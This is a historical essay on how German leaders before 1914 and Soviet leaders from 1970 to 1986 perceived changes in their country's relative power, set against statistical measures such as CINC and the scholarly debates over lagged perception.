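Most observers before 1904 thought Russia was getting stronger. Wohlforth dates its rise from the reforms that followed the war with Turkey in the late 1870s. German officials took this rise seriously. *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, a working paper by Tessman, Peltier and Higgins on German perceptions of power, quotes an official who in about 1886 described a war by Germany and Austria-Hungary against France and Russia as "a difficult and indeed an unequal one".

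Japan's victory over Russia ended Germany's respect for Russian power. Tessman and colleagues write that German internal reports stressed Russia's strength until the war was over, and that German leaders then became uniformly dismissive. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who took over the foreign ministry in 1910, said Russia knew it stood no chance in a war with Germany.

The first serious test came in October 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia against Russian opposition. *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (Roads to the Great War, 2021), which reprints Wohlforth's account of German opinion, reports that the prevailing view in Berlin was that no rational Russian would risk a war. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow agreed with the Austrian foreign minister that Russia was hardly in a position to pursue an active policy. Chief of the General Staff Helmuth von Moltke wrote to his Austrian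 counterpart, Conrad von Hötzendorf, that such favourable conditions for a war were unlikely to return. Russia gave way in March 1909.

German opinion of Russia's existing strength hardly changed over the next five years. In 1912 a war in the Balkans threatened to draw in both Austria-Hungary and Russia. The German embassy in St Petersburg, the foreign minister, the chancellor, the war minister, the General Staff and the Kaiser all thought Russia too weak to act, and Moltke reported that it was behind in reorganizing and equipping its army. In October 1913 Kaiser Wilhelm II told the Austrian foreign minister that he would not have to worry about Russia for the next six years. He had heard at second hand that Tsar Nicholas considered war impossible for that long, and he also expected the fear of revolution to restrain Russia.

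Expectations of Russia's future power, however, changed a great deal. By 1914 Russia's finances looked strong and its economy was growing. Russia was also adopting the Great Programme, a four-year plan to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917, and French loans were to pay for new railways towards the German frontier. In May Moltke told Conrad that waiting would reduce their chances, because Germany could not compete with Russia in numbers. German naval officers also expected huge increases in the Russian fleet. Most officials still had a low opinion of the existing Russian army.

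The Germans were in effect using two sets of measures. They judged whether Russia could fight now by its equipment, the progress of its army reforms and the danger of revolution, all of which observers had to assess on the spot. The British military attaché in St Petersburg noted in 1908 that his German colleague had an "exceedingly unfavorable opinion" of the Russian army. The Germans estimated Russia's strength in 1917 by counting people, soldiers, money and railway lines. Russia had long had more people and soldiers than Germany. Its population was already far larger in 1909, when nobody in Berlin was alarmed. The numbers frightened the Germans only when they began to believe that Russia could organize, equip and pay for an army to match its population.

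Opinion in other capitals varied. British naval observers doubted the quality of the Russian fleet, but thought this mattered little because a blockade could not do Russia much harm. In Vienna, General Auffenberg believed that Austria-Hungary had a fair chance against Russia even without German help, and that Germany and Austria-Hungary together would defeat Britain, France, Italy and Russia combined. The Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, told an official that Russia, even with French support, would be indisputably inferior to Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917 or perhaps 1918.

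His dates are close to the German ones. Moltke thought in 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and the Kaiser's estimate of six years ran to 1919. German leaders seem to have been roughly right about the timing of Russian rearmament, or at least no more wrong than the minister in charge of it. They were less accurate about what Russia could do immediately. Its armies entered East Prussia in the third week of August 1914, sooner than the German war plan allowed for, though their defeat at Tannenberg confirmed the Germans' low opinion of how well they would fight. Nobody can check the larger forecast of an overwhelming Russia in 1917, because the war destroyed the Russian Empire.

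### Where the figures disagree with the beliefs

The figures that scholars use for these years show almost the opposite. Tessman and colleagues recalculated the data behind CINC as shares among the six European great powers. Russia's share peaked at 30.6 per cent in 1905, compared with an average of 18.8 per cent for 1871 to 1914. The index counts soldiers and military spending, so it reflected Russia's mobilization for the war with Japan but not the fact that Russia was losing.

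The political scientist Alan Ned Sabrosky concluded from the Correlates of War figures that the great powers were still roughly in equilibrium in 1905 and that by 1910 the balance had tilted towards France, Russia and Britain. Wohlforth replies that people at the time thought the balance was most disturbed in 1905, when Russia was out of action, and began to recover only in 1910. He makes a similar objection to Doran, who with Wes Parsons dated the peak of Germany's relative power to 1902. Judging by opinion at the time, Germany peaked between 1906 and 1909.

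Such differences can change a statistical result. Singer and his colleagues had found that an even spread of power went with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. They measured the spread with an index that runs from 0, when all the major powers are equal, to 1, when a single state has all the power. Just before the First World War the index stood at 0.208, close to its lowest value. Wohlforth cut Russia's share of world power from 18 per cent to 10 and gave the difference to Germany, to match what people believed. This raised the index to 0.244, close to its average of 0.250, so power no longer appeared unusually equal when the war began. Three very large wars account for much of the twentieth-century finding, and Wohlforth thinks the finding would disappear if the figures for the Second World War were wrong by as much.

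He admits that the 10 per cent is somewhat arbitrary. No document gives that figure, since German officials did not express Russian power as a percentage. The direction of the correction is much more certain than its size. Material figures change slowly unless an army mobilizes, and Russia's population and steelworks were about the same after its defeat as before. German opinion of Russia fell much further than those figures did, and German fear of Russia's future then rose much faster than they did.

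### A formula for slow perception

Tessman and colleagues tried to quantify this kind of belief in a paper that dates from 2012 or later and seems never to have appeared in a journal. They start from anchoring, the psychological tendency to begin with an existing estimate and adjust it too little. They also assume that people accept good news about themselves more readily than bad, and that leaders revise their view of their own state more often than their view of others.

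In an ordinary year the model works like this:

perceived share this year = (1 − w) × perceived share last year + w × this year's true share

Here w is the weight leaders give to the new figure. It is 50 per cent when Germany is gaining, 10 per cent when Germany is losing, 10 per cent when a rival is losing and 2 per cent when a rival is gaining. The "true" share comes from the CINC data.

Suppose a rival's true share rises by one point a year, from 20 per cent to 30. After the first year, German leaders estimate it at 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 21 = 20.02. After the second, they estimate it at 0.98 × 20.02 + 0.02 × 22, or about 20.06. After ten years, the true share is 30, but the perceived share is only about 21. The table gives the result of the same ten-point change in each of the four cases.

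| Change over ten years | Weight of new figure | True share at end | Perceived share at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany rises from 20 | 50% | 30 | 29.0 |
| Germany falls from 30 | 10% | 20 | 25.9 |
| A rival falls from 30 | 10% | 20 | 25.9 |
| A rival rises from 20 | 2% | 30 | 21.0 |

Certain events trigger a reassessment, in which leaders replace their old estimate with the latest true figure. German leaders reassess a foreign state's power after it changes its political regime, fights another major power, or suffers more than 5,000 battle deaths in a war. A much smaller clash is enough for them to reassess Germany's own power, such as the naval dispute with Britain and the United States over Samoa. In the example, a reassessment at the end of the ten years would raise the rival's perceived share by about nine points at once, after a rise of one point over the whole decade.

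Another rule applies when a state loses a war to a weaker one. For four years, leaders discount the loser's army by the ratio between the two sides' forces at their wartime peak. If the winner had 60 soldiers for every 100 of the loser's, leaders would count a later army of one million as 600,000. The discount then fades, and the same army counts as about 667,000 in the fifth year, 800,000 in the sixth and one million in the seventh. Leaders discount the loser's military spending in the same way.

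The discount produces a deep fall for Russia after 1905, which Tessman and colleagues put at almost 15 percentage points, and then a steep recovery. It applies in full from 1906 to 1909, fades in 1910 and 1911, and is gone in 1912.

### Testing the formula against the documents

To see whether German leaders thought this way, Tessman and colleagues collected every reference to national power in a four-volume English selection of German diplomatic documents. They concentrated on 1904 to 1913, when their model conflicts with the plain CINC figures on both Britain and Russia.

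By the CINC index, Germany drew level with Britain in about 1903 or 1904. In the model, German leaders see the two as level seven to eight years later, because they are slow to accept that Britain is losing ground. Of 52 comments on British power, 41 fitted the model, 7 were ambiguous and 4 did not fit. In late 1904, for example, Bülow wrote that England was so superior at sea that no thinking person could speak of a German attack. In 1908 he added that Germany could not afford both a great army and a great navy, and that the gap in warships would stay about the same for a long time.

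The researchers found only 18 comments on Russia. Of these, 13 fitted the model, 2 did not and 3 were ambiguous. Excluding ambiguous comments, the model fits about nine in ten for each country.

The result is weaker than it looks, partly because the sizes of the weights were chosen subjectively, as the paper acknowledges. Only their order (leaders register their own state's gains fastest and rivals' gains slowest) comes from psychology. The paper reports that quite different weights give similar results, but a weight of 2 per cent is still extreme. Leaders who learned at that rate would need about 34 years to absorb half of a single lasting gain by a rival, which is longer than most careers in government.

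The authors also judged the documents themselves, knowing which dates would support their model. All three coded one volume to keep their standards consistent, but this knowledge could still have biased their coding. Their argument that Germans would have called for conflict far more aggressively in 1904 if they had thought themselves Britain's equals is also loose, because a state that expects to keep gaining has a good reason to wait even after it has drawn level.

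The comments on Britain mostly concern ships and money, but CINC does not count ships. Bülow was right that the German navy was much weaker than the British, and it was still weaker in 1914. A German who read the naval lists correctly every year would have written much the same sentences as one whose view of the overall balance was seven years out of date. The documents therefore cannot show that German perceptions lagged. German officials may only have been measuring Britain by its fleet, as British MPs did when they counted battleships.

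The late date for parity also depends on which wars the authors count. Britain lost more than 5,000 men in battle in the Boer War, which seems to meet their threshold. But the war is missing from their list of reassessments, presumably because Correlates of War does not treat it as a war between states. If they had included it, the perceived British share would have dropped to the true figure in about 1903, and most of the seven-year delay would probably have disappeared. They themselves say that German views of British decline sharpened after the Boer War.

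The Russian half of the test has a different weakness. The recovery of 1910 to 1912 follows automatically from the rule that a defeat counts for four full years and fades over the next two. The authors knew of Wohlforth's finding that Russia's perceived power had fallen and risen quickly, so the rule reproduces a pattern he had already described. It also produces the wrong kind of recovery. In the model, Russia's present power recovers, but Moltke in 1912 and the Kaiser in October 1913 still thought Russia unfit to fight. The authors quote remarks from 1914 in support, by Moltke and by Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Bülow's successor as chancellor, but these are about what Russia would become. The formula averages only past and present figures, so it leaves out the expected growth in Russian power that worried Berlin by 1914.

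The model is more useful as a precise version of an old idea. It shows that if states adjust their estimates slowly for a long period and then reassess once, those estimates jump suddenly, as the perceptual model predicts, even if the true balance changes at a steady rate. In the example, the nine-point jump occurs without panic or any new information beyond ten years of neglected figures. The 18 comments on Russia are too few to establish whether German officials behaved this way.

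### The argument for an early war

German military planning made Russia's growth more dangerous to Germany than it would otherwise have been. Under the Schlieffen Plan, nearly the whole army would attack France first, then move east by rail after about six weeks to meet the Russians, whom the planners expected to mobilize slowly. Every new Russian railway shortened the time Germany had to defeat France. Once Russia could attack in strength before France had fallen, the plan would fail, so Germany faced something like a deadline even though power was shifting gradually. The political scientist Dong Sun Lee traces Germany's motive for a preventive war, meaning a war fought now to avoid a worse one later, partly to this strategy.

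According to Roads to the Great War, Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, in May 1914 that Germany's enemies would be so strong in two or three years that he did not know how he could deal with them. He said Germany was "still more or less a match" for them at present. He saw no alternative to a preventive war and wanted German policy to aim at bringing one about soon.

Bethmann shared the fear, though he was much more cautious. He wondered aloud whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since "in a few years the Russians would be here anyway", a remark that appears in Schools History's *Van Evera on beliefs about threats to German independence (pre-1914)*. According to the diary of his adviser Kurt Riezler, he said in July 1914 that the future belonged to Russia, which was growing and growing and becoming an ever greater nightmare. Some historians suspect that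 Riezler later rewrote that month's entries, which weakens them as evidence.

German leaders reasoned differently about Britain. A diplomat, Count Bernstorff, argued that "every hour by which the struggle is postponed is a gain for us", because German strength was increasing while Britain had passed its peak. The shipowner Albert Ballin gave the same advice in 1908, also arguing that Germany would benefit from waiting. The belief that Germany was rising relative to Britain favoured patience, while the expectation that it would fall behind Russia favoured war. A single measure of German power, whether actual or perceived, does not show this difference.

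Scholars still dispute how much the fear of Russia contributed to the decision for war. In the 1960s the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility, and that its aggressive policy came from ambition and domestic political instability. On this view Russia's growth mattered because it would soon put German mastery of Europe out of reach. Marc Trachtenberg criticizes Fischer's thesis in an essay. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker found the essay interesting but flawed, according to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international history. Moltke's words of May 1914 don't settle the dispute, because a general could have said them whether he wanted to save Germany's position or enlarge it.

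Mulligan and Levy (2019), in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, doubt that German leaders were uniformly pessimistic. They argue that many German economic and political leaders in 1913 and 1914 expected continued peace and trade to improve Germany's position in Europe. They are responding to Copeland, who argued that from the 1890s Germany expected its access to trade to get worse and that this made it aggressive. Germany and Russia were among each other's most important commercial partners. Riezler himself argued in a 1913 book that one nation's expansion no longer came at the expense of others as much as before.

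Mulligan and Levy also suggest that as loans, trade deals and expert missions became important means of influence, Russia and Austria-Hungary lost ground to richer states and turned to military policy to compensate. If so, the Great Programme of rearmament that alarmed Moltke was partly a sign of Russian weakness, which an observer who judged Russia by its army alone would have missed.

The optimists' evidence limits the case for preventive war without refuting it. Most of them had no part in the decision to back Austria-Hungary in July 1914. A handful of men made it, and the Kaiser, Bethmann and Moltke had more influence than bankers or deputies. But the optimists do show that people could look at the available figures without becoming afraid. Russia's growth looked like a threat to a soldier planning a war on two fronts and like a growing market to an exporter.

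A stronger objection is that Germany did not fight when its chances were best. In 1905 Russia could hardly have resisted, and in 1909 Moltke said that conditions were ideal, but the government kept the peace both times. A leader who mainly wanted to exploit Russia's weakness would have acted then. But preventive war requires an expectation of decline as well as a present advantage, and in 1909 few Germans thought that Russia would recover soon. Germany's motive for war grew as its forecasts worsened, even though its advantage was shrinking. This explanation fits the order of events fairly well, although a change in forecasts cannot explain why the crisis came in July 1914 rather than a year earlier or later.

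### Several powers in fear of decline

Other powers shared German leaders' anxiety. Rowe (1999) argues in *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe* that several great powers could reasonably have feared relative decline at the same time, although they could not all have been losing ground to one another.

Rowe's explanation starts from trade, which almost doubled worldwide between 1870 and 1900 and then grew by nearly 50% before the war. According to the Stolper-Samuelson theorem in economics, when a country opens to trade, the owners of whatever it has in abundance gain. All five European powers that Rowe studies had plenty of labour by world standards, so trade raised what their workers could earn. Armies needed the same men, who became less willing to volunteer or put up with conscription as their civilian earnings rose.

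Britain, which had a volunteer army, provides the clearest figures on recruitment. Between 1910 and 1913 it needed 34,000 recruits a year but found an average of 28,577. The minimum height for a recruit fell from five feet eight inches in 1861 to five feet three in 1914. Countries with conscription had political trouble. The German army laws of 1912 and 1913 gave the generals about half the recruits they wanted, and the government needed the assent of the Social Democrats, who insisted on tax reforms in return. France lengthened military service to three years in 1913, but the left made gains in the elections the following spring, and the new prime minister planned to amend the law.

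Each general staff dealt with its own shortages every day but knew much less about its rivals' shortages, because armies kept them secret. The measures states took to cope with their difficulties also looked like strength from abroad. Foreign observers saw the German army laws as a display of national unity, while German generals thought they had reached the limit of what parliament would grant. Russia and France responded by enlarging their armies, which seemed to confirm German fears.

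Rowe adds that better intelligence would not have been enough. The Germans knew something of Russia's trouble in finding good soldiers, but they had no theory from which to predict that it would get worse as Russia traded more. Stolper and Samuelson did not publish such a theory until 1941. Without it, it was natural to assume that a richer Russia would be stronger.

In the formula of Tessman and colleagues, leaders readily accept their own gains and ignore those of rivals, so a rising state should be too confident. In Rowe's account, by contrast, leaders are more aware of their own weaknesses than of their rivals', so even a rising state may think it is falling behind. On the CINC data, Germany's share of European power peaked at 27.6 per cent in 1913. By the formula, German leaders should have been confident that year. Some were, but Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, was not, and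 what he said is closer to Rowe's account.

Rowe calls his evidence preliminary, and he relies on earlier historians for the claim that fears of decline were widespread. General Auffenberg in Vienna was confident, so these fears were not universal. But the shortages are well documented, and Rowe uses them to extend one of Wohlforth's arguments. If everyone could see the balance of power, a weaker challenger would be unlikely to provoke a war, and a weaker defender would be unlikely to insist on the status quo. When the two sides see the balance differently, each may regard the other's demands as unjustified and believe it has good reason to stand firm.

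## Soviet leaders and Soviet decline, 1970 to 1986

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union were far stronger than any other state, and each led an alliance against the other. By most later estimates, the Soviet economy gained on the American one until about 1970 and then fell further behind. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Communist Party from 1964 until he died in November 1982. Yuri Andropov and then Konstantin Chernenko each led it for little more than a year, and Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985.

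The Politburo, a committee of senior Communist Party men that met in secret, made the main decisions. Part of its archive opened after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so historians can now compare some of its records with its members' speeches. In the mid-1970s Soviet spokesmen still said publicly that the world was changing in their favor. By 1980 Politburo members were telling one another that they worried about Soviet power.

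### The correlation of forces

Soviet officials discussed relative power in terms of the "correlation of forces" (*sootnosheniye sil*), meaning the overall balance between the socialist and capitalist camps. *The Soviet Concept of the "Correlation of Forces"* (Deane 1976), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, finds versions of the phrase in the records of a 1903 party congress. Lenin relied on it in January 1918 to argue that Russia had to accept Germany's peace terms. He wrote that the poor peasants would support a socialist revolution but would not at that moment fight a revolutionary war, and that ignoring this would be a fatal blunder.

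The idea was broader than the Western balance of power. Soviet writers held that Western analysts reduced power to military strength, while Marxists compared the strength of social classes across the world. An anti-colonial revolt in Africa or a large communist party in Italy therefore counted in Moscow's favour, as did Soviet tanks and missiles.

In the journal *Kommunist* in February 1974, the party theorist Georgy Shakhnazarov gave one of the fullest accounts of what went into the estimate. His economic criteria included output per person, labour productivity, the pace of growth and the state of science. For armies he listed weapons and firepower, but also morale, commanders' training and the quality of their strategic thinking. His political criteria included how much support a government had and how quickly it could make decisions. He judged international movements by their size, influence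 and unity.

Shakhnazarov thought an analyst could apply this list to one region or one moment, but that the worldwide correlation of forces was "incomparably more complex" because some factors changed in importance or behaved unpredictably. He also warned of "wandering" values, meaning forces that had not yet taken a side. Deane suggests Egypt as an example. Another Soviet writer pointed to factors that were hard to quantify, such as the "general crisis of capitalism". Deane concludes that Soviet leaders assessed single factors and regions fairly systematically but judged the world as a whole intuitively.

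Soviet leaders judged the correlation of forces by feel, so their belief that socialism was bound to win could easily sway their judgement. Soviet spokesmen identified three great shifts, in 1917, after the Second World War, and in 1969 to 1970, and all three favoured socialism. The CINC index, by contrast, uses fixed weights, so a state's score can fall whatever its government hopes.

Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, gave economic growth more importance in the correlation of forces than earlier leaders had. The 1961 party programme made the specific prediction that by 1970 the Soviet Union would pass the richest capitalist countries in output per person. It came nowhere near doing so, though by then Soviet writers could point to a success of a different kind.

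### Optimism after military parity

Around 1969 the Soviet Union reached strategic parity with the United States, meaning rough equality in long-range nuclear weapons. American presidents had long spoken of negotiating from a position of strength. In May 1972 Richard Nixon came to Moscow for a summit, and Soviet writers attributed the new American interest in talks to parity. Georgy Arbatov, director of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada, wrote in June 1972 that the shift in the correlation of forces was "a tangible reality". Two years later Brezhnev said that the leadership had assessed the overall correlation several years before and concluded that a radical change in the international situation was possible.

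Soviet writers also wrote that parity had shifted the main contest from weapons to economics, politics and ideas. If they were right, the Soviet Union had caught up in weapons just as the contest moved to areas where the country was about to fall behind.

After his study of Europe before 1914, William Wohlforth compared Soviet and American perceptions of the balance of power from 1945 to 1989 in *The Elusive Balance* (1993). Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, later checked the book's evidence against Soviet growth rates. Someone who knew only the growth rates would expect great optimism in Moscow in the 1950s, more caution in the 1960s and 1970s, and serious concern in the early 1980s. Wohlforth had found roughly that pattern, except for the optimism that came with military parity around 1970.

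By 1970, Soviet growth had been slowing for a decade. Soviet output reached its highest level relative to American output that year, according to CIA figures. In Doran's terms, the Soviet Union had passed its inflection point around 1960 and was now at its peak. Soviet leaders were right that they had reached parity in missiles, but they wrongly treated parity in one kind of weapon as proof that the whole balance of power was shifting in their favor.

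It is less certain how far Soviet leaders believed their own public optimism. Deane worked from published speeches and journals, and he says it is unclear whether any official reassessment lay behind them. His study was supervised by Richard Pipes, a historian who took a dark view of Soviet aims. Brezhnev also had a domestic reason to present better relations with the West as a product of Soviet strength. Anatoly Chernyaev, an official in the party's international department, wrote in his diary in the early 1970s that Brezhnev and a few other "real politicians" sincerely wanted an accommodation. But he wrote that they had to consider the vast number of people who made their living from the official ideology, especially when presenting their policy. Some of the public optimism may have been meant to satisfy these people.

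### What later estimates show

Apart from the war years, the Soviet economy grew rapidly from the 1920s to the end of the 1950s, but its growth rate fell steadily from 1960. Brooks and Wohlforth compare the official Soviet statistics with estimates by the CIA and by the Russian economist G. I. Khanin. The three sets of figures differ widely on how much the country produced but show the same trend. The official figures exaggerated output but showed a steeper fall in growth than the CIA's did. A Soviet leader who trusted the official figures therefore had more reason to worry about the future than an American who read the CIA's.

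A sharper break came in the mid-1970s, most clearly in industrial production and productivity. Growth rates halved between 1975 and 1980. New investment and research spending both brought smaller returns. The table gives more of the evidence that Brooks and Wohlforth collected.

| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet output compared with American (CIA) | 1970 | 57 per cent, the highest ever |
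| Young men trying to avoid military service | 1964–73 | 27 per cent |
| Young men trying to avoid military service | 1974–78 | 38 per cent |
| Defence spending as a share of Soviet output | early 1980s | 15 to 20 per cent |
| Change in foreign patents granted to Soviet scientists | 1981–85 | down almost 11 per cent |
| Personal computers made in the Soviet Union | 1987 | 51,000 |
| Personal computers made in the United States | 1987 | 8,668,000 |

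The figure of 57 per cent is probably too high, as some of the CIA's own economists have said, but the direction of change after 1970 does not depend on it. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. At that rate, a country with 57 per cent of its rival's output would fall to about 52 per cent in a decade.

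Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union declined faster than Britain did before 1914, when British growth lagged behind German growth by 0.8 points a year. But their own totals for 1893 to 1913, 56 per cent growth in Britain and 90 per cent in Germany, imply annual rates of 2.25 and 3.26 per cent, a gap of about one point. By that measure, the Soviet Union and Britain were declining relative to their rivals at the same speed. Their claim that the Soviet slowdown was more abrupt is better supported. Soviet citizens had been used to very rapid growth for two generations when the growth rate halved in five years, whereas Britain took a generation to slow down by a comparable amount.

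Total output also understates the problem, because it measures quantity better than quality. Soviet goods wore out quickly and some were useless from the start, but the statistics counted them all. Most economists suspect that a Soviet-type economy with measured growth of 3 per cent a year was barely avoiding decline. The Soviet Union lagged furthest in electronics, where American firms made about 170 personal computers for every Soviet one in 1987. American firms were also sharing research with firms in Japan and Western Europe, through a fast-growing number of joint projects that excluded the Soviet Union.

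The Soviet Union spent at least four times as large a share of its output on defence as the United States did. Officials in Moscow disagreed about the figure. Gorbachev put it at 20 per cent. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defence industry, argued in the late 1980s that it was under 12 per cent, though he later conceded that it might have been 15.

Some signs of trouble were visible without good statistics. Life expectancy fell and infant mortality rose in the mid-to-late 1970s, which no industrialized country had experienced before in peacetime. Shortages and production backlogs multiplied, and local officials dealt with them every day.

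### What the Politburo said, 1980 to 1986

The historian Mark Kramer found that Politburo transcripts from 1980 to 1982 are full of apprehensive comments about the country's relative power. Those from 1983 and 1984 contain similar remarks, often in the same language that Gorbachev's colleagues used from 1987 to 1989. Vadim Medvedev, later a member of the Politburo, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed industrial growth had stopped at the start of the 1980s and real incomes had fallen. Their assumption was closer to Khanin's gloomy estimate than to the official one.

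According to a CIA study (1997), the KGB also saw the "correlation of forces" turning against the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. Soviet officials could therefore use this old concept to describe a decline, at least in secret.

The Soviet decision not to send troops into Poland in 1981 reflects this concern most clearly. In 1980 Solidarity, an independent trade union, grew into a mass opposition movement that threatened communist rule. Soviet troops had crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and ended a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Andropov, who had been ambassador in Budapest and then head of the KGB, had strongly supported both interventions. But on 10 December 1981 he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union did not intend to send troops into Poland. If Solidarity took control, he said, "that's the way it will be". The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the party's chief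 ideologist, Mikhail Suslov, also ruled out troops.

Andropov's reason was largely economic. He warned that the West would impose heavy sanctions, and said the leadership had to be "concerned above all with our own country". According to the memoirs of a KGB colleague, he had already said in 1980 that the quota for interventions abroad was exhausted.

The Politburo never had to accept that outcome, because three days after the meeting the Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, declared martial law and suppressed Solidarity with his own forces. Kramer at first regarded Andropov's remark about Solidarity as an anomaly. Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, replies that nobody at the meeting contradicted it. Jaruzelski had wanted a promise of Soviet help in case his crackdown failed, and the Politburo refused, even though it knew that he might then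 do nothing. This refusal is better evidence than Andropov's words, because it carried a real risk of losing Poland.

In October 1982, a few weeks before he died, Brezhnev gathered his commanders and lectured them about controlling defence spending. In 1984 Chernenko warned the East European allies to meet their economic responsibilities. The Soviet Union was sending them oil and raw materials that it could have sold elsewhere, in return for goods that few buyers outside the bloc would have bought at a decent price.

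Gorbachev spoke openly about Soviet decline, a concern his predecessors had mostly kept to themselves. In a speech on 10 December 1984, three months before he took office, he said that only an intensive acceleration of the economy would let the country enter the new millennium as a great power. In February 1986 he told the party congress that multinational corporations held nearly 80 per cent of the capitalist world's patents for new machinery and technology. That October he warned the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race, "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". He also expected Japan and West Germany to add their strength to America's soon.

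Gorbachev's early policies did not match these warnings. The five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 increased military spending, which Brezhnev had restrained. Gorbachev tried to win the war in Afghanistan by escalating it, and he sent more arms to Soviet clients in the developing world. He seems to have thought faster growth would soon pay for all this. He made large cuts only after growth had failed to recover, beginning with the half-million troop reduction he announced in December 1988.

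### The dispute over timing

The Politburo recognized the Soviet decline about five years after it began, if it began with the break of the mid-1970s. The lag was about ten years if the decline began in 1970, when relative output peaked, and about twenty if it began when growth first slowed. Scholars who have read much the same documents disagree about how long the lag was and how much the decline explains.

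Brooks and Wohlforth think perception followed decline closely. They reason that people can recognize a trend only after it has lasted several years, because a bad year or two may be part of a normal cycle. Each further year without recovery is evidence of a deeper problem. They therefore expect a break in the mid-1970s to become an issue for policymakers in the late 1970s or early 1980s, and to cause more alarm every year after that. The Politburo's records fit this expectation well.

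They also consider whether Gorbachev saw decline only because he had already adopted new ideas. If he had, officials who rejected those ideas should have seen a different balance of power, but they did not. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, took part in the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. Yet he said in a 1999 interview that the Soviet Union had lacked the power to oppose the United States and its allies and had needed a way out of the arms race. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB chief and another of the plotters, admitted that the country had seriously lagged behind in technology. Recollections from years later are usually weak evidence, but these men blamed Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse, so they had a strong reason to claim that the country could have carried on.

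The theory is hard to test because, as Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge, nobody has settled how long a lag must be before it counts against them. In an earlier article, Wohlforth had suggested that new ideas about policy reached the top leadership in 1982 or 1983. Kramer then pointed to transcripts from 1980, and Brooks and Wohlforth easily accommodated the earlier date. To make their case properly, they would have to show why the lag should be measured from the mid-1970s and how many years without new ideas after that would have proved them wrong.

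Kramer accepts that Soviet leaders saw the decline early, but argues that this counts against Wohlforth's account. If the perception of decline caused Gorbachev's retreat from the Cold War, it should have had a similar effect on his predecessors, who also perceived it. Andropov responded to economic trouble by tightening labour discipline and cracking down on corruption, and he wanted to give the KGB more power. When Gromyko told the Politburo in March 1983 that difficulties in Afghanistan made a political settlement necessary, Andropov angrily refused. He said the Soviet Union was fighting American imperialism there and "we cannot back down". Kramer concludes that perceptions of weakness mattered much less than Wohlforth supposed, and that a change of ideology played some part, perhaps a decisive one.

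Wohlforth (2000) argues in *Ideology and the Cold War* that Gorbachev began with small remedies much like Andropov's, because governments facing decline first try whatever does not threaten their accepted ideas. By 1988 the Soviet Union had been stagnating for a decade and two rounds of modest reform had failed, so its leaders had far better evidence than before that the system itself was at fault.

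This is a good reply for 1985 and 1986, when Gorbachev's foreign policy resembled Andropov's, but it is less complete for 1988. The budget deficit grew from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent two years later, and Gorbachev's attempt to speed up the economy helped cause the increase. Part of the pressure on him therefore came from choices that another leader might not have made.

Kramer would have to show that a man with Andropov's convictions would still have refused to retreat if he had faced the figures of 1988. No document can show this, because Andropov died in February 1984. The best substitute is the behaviour of conservatives who lived through the later crisis. Most of them went along with the retreat, but they did not start it, and Brooks and Wohlforth concede that nobody can know how far they wanted it. A leader may also recognize decline and stop expanding long before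 he is ready to give anything up. Andropov declined a new and expensive commitment in Poland, but in Afghanistan he would have had to abandon a war that the Soviet Union was already fighting.

Trachtenberg dates these developments a decade earlier. He argues that Soviet leaders had understood their economic problem since the late 1960s, and that it was already restraining their foreign policy under Brezhnev. The Soviet economist V. S. Nemchinov warned in 1964 that over-centralized planning would sooner or later collapse, and Brezhnev gave a major speech on the country's economic difficulties in 1969. Trachtenberg also uses Brooks and Wohlforth's own charts as evidence against their dating. In those charts, the slowdown appears to begin in the late 1960s, and Soviet growth seems to have fallen below American growth in about 1974, well before the date they give for it.

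He then lists cases of restraint. In 1972 Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin suggested cancelling Nixon's visit because of the American bombing of Hanoi, but Brezhnev and Gromyko refused. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Brezhnev said that the Soviet Union would not fight for the Arabs. That same year he hinted to the leader of the Italian communists that he did not want their party to enter the government, because it would alarm the West.

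The obvious objection to Trachtenberg's argument is the Soviet military build-up of the 1970s, which frightened many Americans. He responds by citing later CIA estimates that Soviet defence spending grew by 2.5 per cent a year in that decade while the economy grew by 2.7 per cent. A government trying to win an arms race before its economy failed would presumably have raised spending faster. But Soviet spending was already very high, and Trachtenberg acknowledges that historians know little about what Soviet leaders hoped to achieve with it. Soviet involvement in Angola in 1975 and the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 also fit his argument poorly, though he argues that the Soviets had no clear plan in Angola and invaded Afghanistan reluctantly to avoid a loss.

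To establish his case, he would need records from the late 1960s and early 1970s in which leaders gave economic weakness as the reason for a particular act of restraint, as Andropov did in 1981. The earlier decisions could just as easily have come from fear of nuclear war or a wish for Western trade, and a state that felt strong might have had the same motives.

Trachtenberg's dates raise a further difficulty because a country's growth can slow without its relative power declining. In 1969 the Soviet economy was growing more slowly than it had ten years before, but it was still gaining on the American one. Brezhnev could admit that planning worked badly and still believe that his country was catching up. That belief would also make the optimism of 1970 consistent with his speech of the previous year. Trachtenberg has good evidence that the leadership knew early about its economic trouble,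 but the evidence that it knew it was losing ground to the United States is much stronger for 1980.

### One rival or several

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Soviet leaders had no choice of which rival to measure their country against. They compared it with the United States, which gave them one clear standard by which to see that they were falling behind. Britain before 1914, by contrast, had several rivals, and its position looked different depending on which one it was compared with, as in the battleship counts of 1904.

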